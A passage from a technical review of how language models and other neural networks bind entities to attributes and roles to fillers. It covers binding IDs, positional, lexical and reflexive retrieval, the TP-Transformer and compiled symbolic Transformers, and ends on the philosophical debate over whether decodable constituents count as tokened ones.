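| Exchange the attributes' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the entities' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Exchange both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

Exchanging one set of tags reverses nearly all the answers, and exchanging both sets restores them. Applying random vectors to one set has no effect.

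The model can also use the edited connection in further reasoning. In a harder task, the question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked for a person's favourite colour. The larger LLaMA-65b scored 73% for the first entity and 79% for the second. Exchanging one set of tags lowered these scores to 24–28%, and exchanging both brought them back to 71% and 77%.

In LLaMA-13b, weighted sums of tag differences also worked as tags, so tags don't have to come from a fixed list. But when the two pairs' tags were too close together, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart.

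### How general the tags were

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the edits worked better in larger models. They also took tag differences from one task and used them in another. With three pairs in the text, so that chance was 33%, the results on the capitals task were:

| Source of the tag differences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
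| The capitals task itself | 88% |
| The same facts, with all names before all countries | 87% |
| People and the fruits they like | 80% |
| Colours and shapes | 71% |
| People and short biographies | 47% |
| No differences added | 30% |

The low score for biographies is understandable because each attribute is about a sentence long and doesn't fit in one token's vector. The other scores suggest that the models use the same set of tags for different kinds of facts.

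Multiple-choice questions were an exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13b, a fine-tuned model, two versions of a list of options. One assigned C to "Negative" and A to "Positive", and the other swapped the letters. "Negative" comes first in both, so its vectors should contain the same word and the same tag. But copying the vectors for "ative" and the following space from one version to the other almost always changed the letter the model chose, so those vectors must have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

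### Order, lookbacks and propositions

Later work suggested that the tags record order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, to look for a small binding subspace. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes the subspace they found as encoding the order of entities and attributes. Moving an entity's vector along this subspace made the model connect the entity to a different attribute.

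Prakash and colleagues (2025) called the retrieval step a lookback. In the example, the vector for "Rome" contains an address, such as "second pair". The question about Bob puts a matching pointer in the vector of the last token. An attention head then finds the address that matches the pointer and copies "Rome" to the last token. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), earlier analyses found that the order information forms at the entities' tokens in the middle layers and then moves to the last token.

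Researchers could also use a binding subspace to find out what a model has represented about its input without asking it a question. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used such a subspace to build propositional probes, which extract statements such as "Bob lives in Rome" from a model's vectors. Unlike role probes, propositional probes show which words belong together.

### Three ways to retrieve an answer

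Most of these experiments used only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied texts with up to 20 groups of bound items and found that order alone could not explain the models' answers. They distinguish three mechanisms, which differ in what the last token's vector contains just before retrieval:

- The **positional** mechanism stores the number of the group, such as "fourth".
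- The **lexical** mechanism stores the item in the question, such as "Tim", and looks for what is bound to it.
- The **reflexive** mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, such as "tea", and looks for that item in the text.

The reflexive mechanism exists because these models read from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can include information about Tim, so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by searching for a vector that contains Tim. The same kind of search fails for "Who loves tea?", because the vector for "Tim" can't include information about tea, which comes later in the sentence.

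Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the vector for "Tim" contains a pointer to Tim, which the model copies into the vector for "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer from the earlier "tea" into the new token's vector. It then copies the pointer to the last token and follows it back to Tim.

### Making the mechanisms disagree

On an ordinary question, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used activation patching with two texts arranged so that each mechanism predicts a different result:

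| Group | Original text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the last token's vector from the other text into the original one, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. If the vector stores the position "second", the model should answer jam, the second item in the original text. If it stores the word "Ann", the model should answer ale, which Ann loves in the original text. If it stores a pointer to pie, the model should answer pie. If copying the vector has no effect, the answer should remain tea.

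The answer "pie" doesn't show whether the patched vector held a pointer or the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the other text with "cod", which doesn't occur in the original text. After the patch, the model didn't answer "cod", as expected if the vector held a pointer, because the original text contained no "cod" to point to. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it was able to give an answer that wasn't in the text. The vector at the earlier layer therefore held only a pointer.

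Another experiment blocked attention between particular tokens. When the answer came first in its group, as Tim does, blocking attention from the question's item to its earlier occurrence and to the next token reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later in the group, blocking attention from the question's item to every entity in the text still left accuracy at 90%. These results match the proposal, because a reflexive pointer has to come from the earlier text, while a lexical search can start from the word in the question.

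### Where in the text each mechanism works

With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism determined Gemma-2-2B's answers almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many other answers there matched none of the three predictions but were close to the predicted position, so the model seems to have represented the target group's position only roughly.

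The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were stronger in the middle. Which one dominated depended on the answer's position within its group. In groups of three items, models relied on the reflexive mechanism for the first item, mainly on the lexical mechanism for the last, and on both for the middle item.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine showed the same pattern on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B also showed it on eight other tasks, including ones about Python dictionaries and laboratory experiments. In the Qwen family, the positional mechanism was more effective in larger models.

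The positional mechanism weakened in the middle of the list as the number of groups grew from 3 to 20. Padding the shorter texts to the length of the longest one had little effect on this pattern, so the number of groups matters more than the number of words. These results explain why earlier experiments with two or three pairs found mainly positional retrieval, since a short list has almost no middle positions.

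The percentages show which mechanism determines the model's answer when an experimenter makes the three point to different answers, but not how much each contributes to an ordinary answer, when all three point to the same one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism and one of the other two point to the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer.

### A formula for the mixture

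Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula to predict the probability of each possible answer after a patch. For the item in group i, the score is the sum of three terms:

- a bell curve centred on the group that the positional mechanism picks out
- a fixed amount if the lexical mechanism points to group i
- a fixed amount if the reflexive mechanism points to group i

The width of the curve and the sizes of the fixed amounts depend on where in the list each mechanism points. With 20 groups, the three positions can combine in 20³ = 8,000 ways. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the results of 150 patches for each combination, fitted the formula to 70% of the averages and tested it on other averages. The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities for Gemma-2-2B, on a scale where 1 means they are identical.

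| Formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| One exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

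Removing the lexical term has little effect when the answer comes first in its group. The same is true of removing the reflexive term when the answer comes last. Both findings agree with the patching results.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues contrast their full formula with the older view that models retrieve one exact position, which averages 0.44. Allowing the position to be imprecise accounts for much of the difference, since the bell curve alone averages 0.76. The full formula's 0.95 comes from comparing averaged probabilities over the 20 candidate answers, so it doesn't mean the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

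They inserted sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups to make the texts more natural. The pattern changed little at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With 10,000 tokens of padding, the lexical mechanism had weakened, and the positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

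### Addresses that carry over to new texts

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, examined how a language model finds the fact in its context that answers a question. In a list such as "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth", the last token's vector changes when the question switches from Petra to Freya. Zhou averaged this change over many lists and called the result an ordinal vector. The effects of particular names and foods average out, so the ordinal vector should represent the step from the first fact to the second.

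Zhou then added ordinal vectors to questions about new lists of four facts. Adding the vector from first to second to a question about the first fact should make the model answer with the second fact's food. To estimate an upper limit, Zhou replaced the last token's vector with the one the same model computes for the question about the other fact.

| Model | Ordinal vector | The model's own vector for the other question |
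|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | 91.9% |

Random vectors of the same length succeeded in at most 0.01% of cases. The new lists shared no complete name or food with the lists used to derive the ordinal vectors, so the test used new combinations of position and word. A model with a separate code for each such combination would probably fail it.

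The ordinal vectors left much unexplained in Gemma and Llama, possibly because the edited vector still contained a lexical signal from the name in the question. A further experiment is consistent with this. When Zhou replaced the whole vector with one from a different list, the models picked the fact in the matching position in 80.9%, 72.0% and 51.3% of cases, compared with 55.5%, 44.3% and 25.8% for ordinal vectors on the same lists. The replacement vector refers to a name that the new list doesn't contain, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that models fall back on position when the lexical and reflexive signals refer to nothing in the context.

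Zhou also tested whether models count facts or names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the question's vector was closer to the average vector for the fact's number than to the average vector for the name's number.

### Entities and relations in a grid

A text may state more than one thing about each person. For example, it may say "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" and then that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. A single tag per person would connect Jose with both Austin and Berlin without distinguishing his birthplace from his current home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, therefore looked for two numbers in the vector of each attribute, one for the entity and one for the relation.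 Berlin would have the pair (2, 2), for the second person and the second relation.

Dai and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. A regression could predict both numbers from a few directions in the middle layers, and the vectors formed a grid when plotted along the two main directions. A regression that successfully finds directions that predict two numbers will tend to produce such a grid, so the experiments in which they edited the vectors are better evidence that the models use it. They asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where the model has to take the relation from "Perm" and the person from "Jose". Shifting the relation number at the example city lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the city for the next relation. Shifts along random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.

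The evidence for a grid shared by different topics is weaker. Directions learned from one topic predicted the numbers in another with varying success. The predictions improved when Dai and colleagues shifted the vectors by the average difference between the topics. But they computed a separate shift for each cell of the grid, so choosing the right shift requires already knowing the two numbers the method is supposed to predict.

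Zhou's results suggest a single running count instead. He stated four facts about two people and two relations, such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Alice carries the pear", and then rearranged them. In Qwen, when the question switched to the other person, an ordinal vector chosen by the facts' new positions succeeded in 69.7% of cases, compared with only 9.0% for the vector chosen by their original positions. The rearrangement should have mattered less if the model used a pure grid of persons and relations. But the two studies examined different vectors. An attribute's vector might encode a position in a grid while the question's vector encodes a count, though a model would then need some way to match them.

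The grid also makes it easier to read out facts. Dai and colleagues took a text in which a CEO lives in Canada and "the person living in Canada is female", and tried to determine from the vector for "female" which person the word describes. They identified the correct person 94–95% of the time, whether or not the text matched gender stereotypes, and report that this is better than the published average for propositional probes.

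### How binding develops in training

In 2025, Wu, Geiger and Millière used symbolic programs to study how transformers learn to bind variables. Zhou studied ordinary language models by repeating his tests on ten versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during training. After 5 billion tokens of text, switching the question from one person to another changed the vector in almost the same direction whichever person came first (cosine 0.98), as if the vector recorded only the name. After 42 billion tokens, reversing the order of the facts largely reversed the change (cosine −0.61), so the model had begun to track order while it still answered only half of the questions correctly.

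Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers so that they could control the data. Each problem had three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens, and the model had to add a third to complete the same pattern. For example, the answer to "cat dog dog, sun moon" is "moon". The third token in each pattern plays the role of A or B, and any word can fill that role.

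For each role, Li and Webb averaged the vectors at the third token. They then subtracted one role's average from a new example and added the other's, an edit of the same form as Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of tags. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model then followed the other pattern. It depended heavily on the training data:

| Training data | Less varied | More varied |
|---|---|---|
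| Number of examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Words tied to one role | near 0% when all were | 98% when none were |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 words | close to 100% with 500 |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

When every word appeared in only one role during training, the models still solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly. They could do this by memorizing each word's role, so a model can be highly accurate on familiar data without a role code that applies to all words. Some models with small vocabularies developed such a code when training continued long after they had learned the task.

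The transformer design mattered less. The flip rate stayed at 90% or more after Li and Webb removed features that seem useful for symbolic processing, and plain perceptrons developed the same signs. Li and Webb report similar results for a task that binds entities to attributes, where the variety of the data again affected whether binding IDs emerged.

### Tags compared with roles

Tags and roles group words in different ways. In "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David", they are:

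| Word | Tag | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | first fact | lover |
| Bob | first fact | loved |
| Carol | second fact | lover |
| David | second fact | loved |

A tag connects words that have different roles in the same fact, while a role connects words that have the same role in different facts. If a text contains several facts about who loves whom, roles alone would not show whether Alice loves Bob or David. Tags would pair Alice with Bob, but would not show which of them loves the other. Feng and Steinhardt's main task needs only tags, because a name and a country can't exchange roles in "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand".

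The position of a fact can still count as a role in the broad sense, as "third in the list" does. With binding IDs, Bob is then a filler and "entity of the second fact" is its role. A TPR puts all the pairs in one vector, but a language model stores Bob and Rome in the vectors of separate tokens. Adding up the tagged vectors would lose the pairing, as it did for the word vectors of "cats chase dogs", so addition is enough for binding only because the model keeps the tokens apart.

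It is harder to establish that a model adds its tags to the words instead of multiplying them, because the additive code for a single token is a special case of the TPR formula. If we append a 1 to the filler vector f and to the role vector r, the table of their products contains every entry of f and r, and W can select and add these to produce f + r. A role–filler fit to one token's vector would therefore succeed whether the model adds or multiplies.

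Additive and multiplicative codes differ in how a city's vector shifts when its tag changes. If the model adds tags, changing the first tag to the second shifts the vectors for Paris and Rome by the same amount, t₂ − t₁. If it multiplies them, the shift for Paris is W(Paris ⊗ (r₂ − r₁)), which depends on the city. Feng and Steinhardt's average shift exchanged the tags almost perfectly, as expected if the code is additive. But a multiplicative code could also pass this test if the vectors for all cities had a large part in common, because the average shift would be nearly right for each city. Computing the shift separately for each city and comparing the results would be a better test.

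The positional mechanism fits this broad sense of role best of the three retrieval mechanisms, since it picks out an item by its place, whatever the item is. The reflexive pointer identifies the filler itself, so it involves no role. The lexical mechanism requires the vector for "tea" to contain Tim as well, and it is closer to a TPR because two fillers then share one vector. For "Alice loves Bob", the vector for "Bob" would have to encode which person the word itself names and which is the partner. The pair-based roles that McCoy and colleagues fitted to GPT-OSS make this distinction, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test how the vectors combine the two fillers. The same holds for direct binding in multiple-choice questions, where one vector contains both an option and its letter.

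The clearest evidence for roles that carry meaning, such as lover and loved one, comes from Zhou's experiment on sentences like "Alice loves Bob". The question's vector depended on which fact the question concerned and which role the answer filled. Averages for each combination of fact and role explained 65–82% of the variation in the three models. Adding one vector for the fact and one for the role explained 58–77%, so the two contributions are largely separate. Changing the role also moved the vector in similar directions for "loves", "trusts", "helps", "visits" and "pays" (cosines of 0.77 to 0.88).

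This could be a general distinction between the one who acts and the one acted upon. But the experiment's sentences were all active, so the lover always came first, and the wording of the question changed with the slot, from "Whom does Alice love?" to "Who loves Bob?". Adding passive sentences and questions would separate the role from name order and question form, as in the crossed sentence families of Dawlah and colleagues.

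## Networks built to bind roles to fillers

Most of the networks discussed so far developed their own codes in training, so researchers had to infer the roles and fillers from the vectors. Some researchers have instead built role–filler binding into the network. They know where the roles and fillers are represented in such a network, so they can use it to check a test, as McCoy and colleagues did with their controls for withheld pairs. They can also compare it with a standard network trained on the same data to find out what explicit binding adds.

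### Compositionality and continuity

Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocompositional computing*, argue that human-level intelligence depends on both compositionality and continuity. Under the compositionality principle, a system builds complex representations from simpler ones and processes them by combining the results of processing their parts. Under the continuity principle, representations are vectors that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so what a system learns about one also applies to nearby ones.

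Their example is the word "lock". A symbolic program can easily combine "lock" and "-able" into "lockable", but it treats "lock" and "fasten" as unrelated symbols. A traditional neural network can apply what it has learned about "lock" to "fasten", because the two words have similar vectors, but it has trouble with a new combination such as "lockable".

Smolensky and colleagues reject a hybrid of separate symbolic and neural parts, because they think that a single representation often needs both properties. In the French phrase "petit ami", for instance, they place the "t" partly at the end of the first word and partly at the start of the second. A TPR can express this with a role halfway between the two positions:

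t ⊗ ½(r₁ + r₂) = ½(t ⊗ r₁) + ½(t ⊗ r₂).

Smolensky and colleagues accept that more data and computing power drove much of the progress in AI, but they also credit the design of newer networks. In a Transformer, attention links each token to others, and these links partly match the relations that linguists draw between words. They call this the first generation of neurocompositional computing. In their view, its weakness is that each layer uses its links to move information but doesn't pass the links on, so later layers have no record of which relation held between two tokens. Their second generation stores the relation in the token's vector as a role bound to a filler.

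The contrast with standard Transformers is less sharp than this suggests. A Transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own output matrix. If head h retrieves the vector v_h, the layer adds up the terms W_h v_h. That sum is a TPR with one fixed role per head, since we can give each head a one-hot role vector and place the matrices W_h side by side to form W. A standard layer can therefore record which head supplied each item, but it lacks a role vector that changes with the token. Training can apparently make up for some of this limitation, since pair-based roles later fitted GPT-OSS best.

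### Copying digits into new positions

To measure what explicit binding adds, Smolensky and colleagues trained three kinds of network to copy lists of five digits. They removed from training every list that had a 1 in first place, a 2 in second place, or any other digit that matched its position. For example, they removed 3 9 7 4 7 because it has a 4 in fourth place. The networks themselves, and not just a model fitted to them, were therefore never trained on the withheld pairs.

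| Network | Perfect on all possible lists, out of 100 copies |
|---|---|
| LSTM | none |
| Standard Transformer | about a third |
| Transformer with explicit binding | over two thirds |

The LSTM did worse as more digits appeared in unfamiliar positions. It often swapped neighbouring digits, which avoided the unfamiliar pair, turning 3 9 7 4 7 into 3 9 4 7 7. Both Transformers lost little accuracy on the new pairs. On lists of the familiar kind, the Transformer with explicit binding reached 100% with about a tenth of the training examples that the other networks needed. Explicit binding therefore made learning faster and more reliable, but the standard Transformer could also encode new pairs without it.

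Explicit fillers can also help trace mistakes. One network that answered questions about Wikipedia articles sometimes gave "Who" in "Dr. Who" the filler for a question word. When it did, it was five times more likely to answer wrongly. This correlation doesn't show that the wrong filler caused the wrong answers, since a confusing passage could cause both.

Smolensky and colleagues concede that nothing in these designs encourages a network to exploit the separation of roles from fillers. They want a third generation of designs to encourage this, and to let one TPR be part of another, as "lockable" is part of "unlockable".

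### How the TP-Transformer binds

The Transformer with explicit binding in the copying test comes from Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019). In their TP-Transformer, each attention head does the following for each token:

1. It retrieves a weighted average of value vectors from other tokens, as in a standard Transformer. This is the filler, v.
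2. It computes a role vector r from the receiving token's own vector, using a learned matrix.
3. It multiplies v and r number by number. A filler (2, 3) with the role (1, −1) becomes (2, −3).

The layer then passes each head's product through that head's output matrix and adds up the results. With ⊙ for number-by-number multiplication, and leaving out constants, the layer's output is

Σ W_h(v_h ⊙ r_h).

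Schlag and colleagues chose this product because it is much smaller than the full table of products.

They argue that attention without roles can confuse (a/b)/(c/d) with (a/d)/(c/b). For example, suppose each token holds one number, and a, b, c and d are 1, 2, 3 and 4. In one layer, each numerator's token adds the denominator's number to its own. In the next, another token adds the two results. This gives (1 + 2) + (3 + 4) = 10 and (1 + 4) + (3 + 2) = 10, so the total doesn't distinguish the two expressions. If each numerator's token first multiplies the number it retrieves by a role, set here to the token's own number, the totals become (1 + 1×2) + (3 + 3×4) = 18 and (1 + 1×4) + (3 + 3×2) = 14.

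The argument omits the non-linear feed-forward step that a standard Transformer applies to each token's vector after attention. If that step squared the numbers, the totals would be 3² + 7² = 58 and 5² + 5² = 50. The next layer could also read the two numerators with different heads. Multiplying by a role is a direct way to distinguish the expressions, but not the only way.

### Mathematics results and learned roles

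Schlag and colleagues trained both designs on the Mathematics Dataset, which has 56 types of school and university problems. The extrapolation problems test whether a network can go beyond its training data.

| Network | Training steps | Familiar kinds of problem | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 500,000 | 75.3% | 52.4% |
| TP-Transformer | 500,000 | 78.3% | 52.2% |
| Transformer | 700,000 | 77.4% | 52.0% |
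| TP-Transformer | 700,000 | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| TP-Transformer | 1,700,000 | 84.2% | 55.4% |

The last row was the best result on this dataset in 2019, but there is no standard Transformer trained for as long to compare it with. With equal training, role vectors added about three points on familiar kinds of problems and almost nothing on extrapolation, where explicit binding should have helped most. The TP-Transformer also had 11% more parameters, which may explain part of its lead.

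To find out what the roles encoded, Schlag and colleagues sorted the role vectors from one head into 20 clusters, using 128 arithmetic problems. Digits in numerators and denominators fell into different clusters. When one fraction was divided by another, the roles in the second fraction were reversed, so the denominator of a denominator had a numerator's role. This matches the rule

(a/b)/(c/d) = (a × d)/(b × c),

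so the roles seem to reflect what a number does in the calculation and not just where it stands. The attention weights of one head also linked the division sign to the digits of its second argument, in one case skipping a numerator that stood between two denominators.

These are interpretations of clusters and attention maps, so they have the same limits as a probe. The design guarantees that a role vector affects the layer's output, but only an edit could show that the answer depends on the distinction between numerator and denominator.

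### A symbolic program compiled into a Transformer

The TP-Transformer learns its roles during training. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) instead write a symbolic program and compile it into a Transformer's weights without any training, so they know the purpose of every connection.

Their main task is to continue a pattern from one example. If the example turns B C V D E into D E V B C, the network must turn F G V J K L into J K L V F G. It has to work out that V separates two parts, which may differ in length, and that these parts swap places.

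The program is a production system, a list of rules that each have a condition and an action. Its first rules parse the prompt by giving every symbol a value for several variables, including these:

| Symbol | Region | Part | Starts its part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | example | second | yes |
| F | new input | first | yes |
| J | new input | second | yes |
| K | new input | second | no |

In TPR terms, the variables are roles and their values are fillers. Each variable has its own block of numbers in the symbol's vector, and a single 1 in the block marks the value. This is the special case of a TPR in which every filler appears unchanged in a separate block. Smolensky and colleagues show that the same computation works if a rotation spreads each variable over the whole vector, and they expect trained networks to spread variables this way.

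Each layer carries out one rule, using attention to check the rule's condition. In the example, the answer starts with the second part, so the network has to find a symbol that belongs to the new input, lies in the second part and starts that part. The dot product of the query with a symbol's key counts how many of these requirements the symbol meets. J meets all three, while D, F and K each meet two. Attention retrieves only a complete match, which is J, and the rule's action writes J into the answer. Further rules determine whether the answer continues the current part, with K, or starts the next one.

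The whole program has 29 rules and therefore 29 layers. The table compares it with three Transformers trained on about 280,000 prompts:

| Test | Trained Transformers | Compiled Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts of the familiar kind | 86–99.97% | 100% |
| Parts of seven symbols, after training on up to four | 63–71% | 100% |
| Seven parts, after training on up to four | 18–33% | 100% |
| Symbols that training used only in a simple repetition task | 0.5–0.7% | 100% |

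The last row resembles the SCAN test with "jump". The trained networks had seen the symbols but had never had to move them around in a template, and they failed almost completely. Language models tested in 2024 scored between 5% and 75% on the pattern task, with GPT-4 scoring highest. Newer models have since replaced them all.

The compiled network's perfect scores are expected, because its designers wrote the solution, but they prove that a network of this kind can process symbols using TPRs. In the 2025 journal version, Smolensky and colleagues stress that their work "addresses computability, and not learnability". The network is also a modified Transformer. Its attention selects one token instead of averaging over several, each variable is forced to a single value, there is no feed-forward step, and the full final vector is passed to the next token. If some layers can repeat, such a network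 can compute anything a computer can, but that doesn't mean training is likely to find these programs.

For testing, the compiled network is most useful as a source of precise hypotheses. Each of its 29 rules specifies what the input, query, key and value vectors should contain, which gives 116 predictions that researchers could check in a trained network with a role–filler fit. Smolensky and colleagues don't expect a layer-by-layer match, since trained Transformers do the task with far fewer layers. They point out that the binding IDs found by Feng and Steinhardt correspond to their own region variable, because both mark which symbols belong to the same part of the prompt.

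A simpler example comes from RASP, an older programming language for Transformers. In its program for reversing a list, as Smolensky and colleagues describe it, each position first computes the matching position at the other end. In a list of five letters numbered from 0, position 1 computes 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. The next layer then copies the letter at the computed position. The computed number is also the original position counted from the right, and right-to-left roles also fitted the trained recurrent networks that reversed lists.

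### Built-in or learned structure

The main evidence that networks can learn role–filler structure through training is that role–filler fits succeed on language models with no built-in mechanism for tensor products. McCoy and colleagues conclude that structure matters for intelligent behaviour, but that networks can acquire it by themselves. They also observe that neural networks now lead in many areas that researchers once regarded as symbolic. Those networks succeeded without the explicit binding that Smolensky and colleagues proposed in 2022.

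*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from tasks in which language models complete ABA or ABB patterns after two examples. It reports that the models developed mechanisms for processing symbols, though the results for GPT-2 were unclear. Li and Webb's results with small Transformers may explain this, since the variety of the training data affected such mechanisms more than the models' design did.

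Learning also reduces the need to specify parts and rules in advance. Designers of symbolic systems had to do this, and decades of such work failed to capture natural language. The same objection applies to the compiled program, but much less to the TP-Transformer, which has a built-in binding operation but learns its own roles.

The argument for building structure into a network is that it could help with combinations outside the training data, such as the longer SCAN commands on which Fu and Liu's language models mostly failed in 2026. But built-in operations don't guarantee success on every new structure. The grammar-based system in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* handled all the lexical types of generalization in COGS but failed on one structural type. Smolensky and colleagues suggest a compromise in which part of each vector would hold variables with discrete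 values and the rest would work as in an ordinary Transformer.

The evidence for the two cases comes mostly from different tests. The role–filler fits use kinds of input that the language models handle well, while the failures occur on unfamiliar combinations. A network could therefore approximate a symbol system on inputs it handles well and depart from it on unfamiliar combinations. On present evidence, role–filler structure can appear without explicit binding. The clearest benefit of explicit binding in the copying test was that networks needed fewer examples and succeeded more often. That benefit matters less to a developer with huge amounts of varied text than to one with little data, but even a huge collection leaves out most of the combinations that a language allows.

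## Does a decodable constituent count as a tokened one?

Training can give a network vectors that closely follow the role–filler formula, but this doesn't settle whether the formula's constituents actually occur in the network. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, argued that they do not occur in Smolensky's tensor products. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), quotes their criterion that one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened".

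Written sentences meet this condition, since nobody can write "Jack loves Jill" without writing "Jack". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes a belief that whales are mammals, for example, as a tokening of a mental representation with that meaning. Tokenings can be lasting states as well as passing events.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The letters "ill" occur whenever "Jack loves Jill" does, but they aren't a constituent of the sentence. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, therefore also requires that what the part represents be part of what the whole represents.

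Fodor and McLaughlin argued that Smolensky's vectors represent syntactic structure without having it, just as the phrase "a sentence with three words" describes something with three words but has five itself. They also argued that a constituent that doesn't occur can't cause anything, so no process can respond to it. They were willing to grant that tensor products have constituents "in an extended sense", and the dispute is about whether that sense is enough.

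### Four criteria and five hard cases

Having a constituent could mean any of the following:

1. The constituent occurs whenever the whole occurs. This is Fodor and McLaughlin's strict criterion.
2. Some function recovers the constituent from the whole.
3. A simple operation, the same for every input, recovers it.
4. It is recoverable, and the system itself uses it.

The table applies these criteria to five cases.

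| Case | Occurs in the whole | Some function recovers it | A simple fixed operation recovers it | The system uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written sentence | yes | yes | yes | if someone reads it |
| Gödel number | no | yes | depends on what counts as simple | depends on the machine |
| Encrypted sentence | no | yes | no | depends on the machine |
| Untrained random network | no | yes | yes | no |
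| Sum of role–filler terms | only with special role vectors | yes, if the roles are independent | yes, if the roles are independent | depends on the later layers |

The second criterion excludes almost nothing. If no two sentences share a representation, some function recovers every word, even if that function is only an enormous lookup table. Fodor and Pylyshyn's single node labelled "A&B" would then have "A" as a constituent, although the node has no parts. A sentence encrypted with a modern cipher would also meet the criterion, even though changing one letter of the sentence alters the encrypted text throughout and only a long computation with the right key restores the words.

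The third criterion excludes the encrypted sentence, but whether it excludes the Gödel number depends on which operations count as simple. In van Gelder's example, "not P" is encoded as 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Dividing by 2 until the result is odd takes three divisions, and 3 is the code for the first symbol, negation. This procedure is short, but it isn't linear. If Q has the code 7, then "not Q" is 2³ × 3⁷ = 17,496. A linear readout of the first symbol would have to give 3 for both 1944 and 17,496, which is possible only if it gives 3 for every number.

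An untrained network shows that even linear recovery is a low standard. Let A, B and C be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and let a network turn a list of two letters into two numbers using weights drawn at random, such as 3, 5, 1 and 2:

- x₁ = 3 × first letter + 5 × second letter
- x₂ = 1 × first letter + 2 × second letter

The list AB becomes (13, 5). The first letter is 2x₁ − 5x₂ = 26 − 25 = 1, and the second is 3x₂ − x₁ = 15 − 13 = 2. These two formulas work for every list, even though the network is untrained.

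This network also fits the role–filler formula exactly. Its vector for AB, (13, 5), is 1 × (3, 1) + 2 × (5, 2), where (3, 1) is the role vector for first place and (5, 2) is the role vector for second place. Someone who had seen C only in second place could predict its vector in first place. Replacing A with C adds 2 × (3, 1) and gives (19, 7), which is the network's vector for CB. If later layers were random too, they would respond to the edited vector exactly as they respond to CB.

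The letters therefore affect what this network does, but the network doesn't use them to perform a task. The fourth criterion has to require such use, or it would exclude almost nothing that the third admits. The surgery experiments on trained networks meet this requirement by counting correct answers, which a random network doesn't give.

### Why the strict criterion depends on coordinates

A sum of role–filler terms passes the strict criterion only with special role vectors that leave each filler's vector unchanged in its own part of the sum. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, treats the presence of these unchanged vectors as accidental in a tensor product system but essential in a classical one.

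The accident can make no difference to the system's behaviour. Take a network that keeps the agent and the patient in separate blocks of its vector h, and whose next layer multiplies h by a matrix A. A second network rotates every vector by a matrix R and uses AR⁻¹ in the next layer. Then

AR⁻¹(Rh) = Ah,

so from that point on the two networks compute exactly the same numbers. By the strict criterion, the fillers occur in the first network's vector but usually not in the second's.

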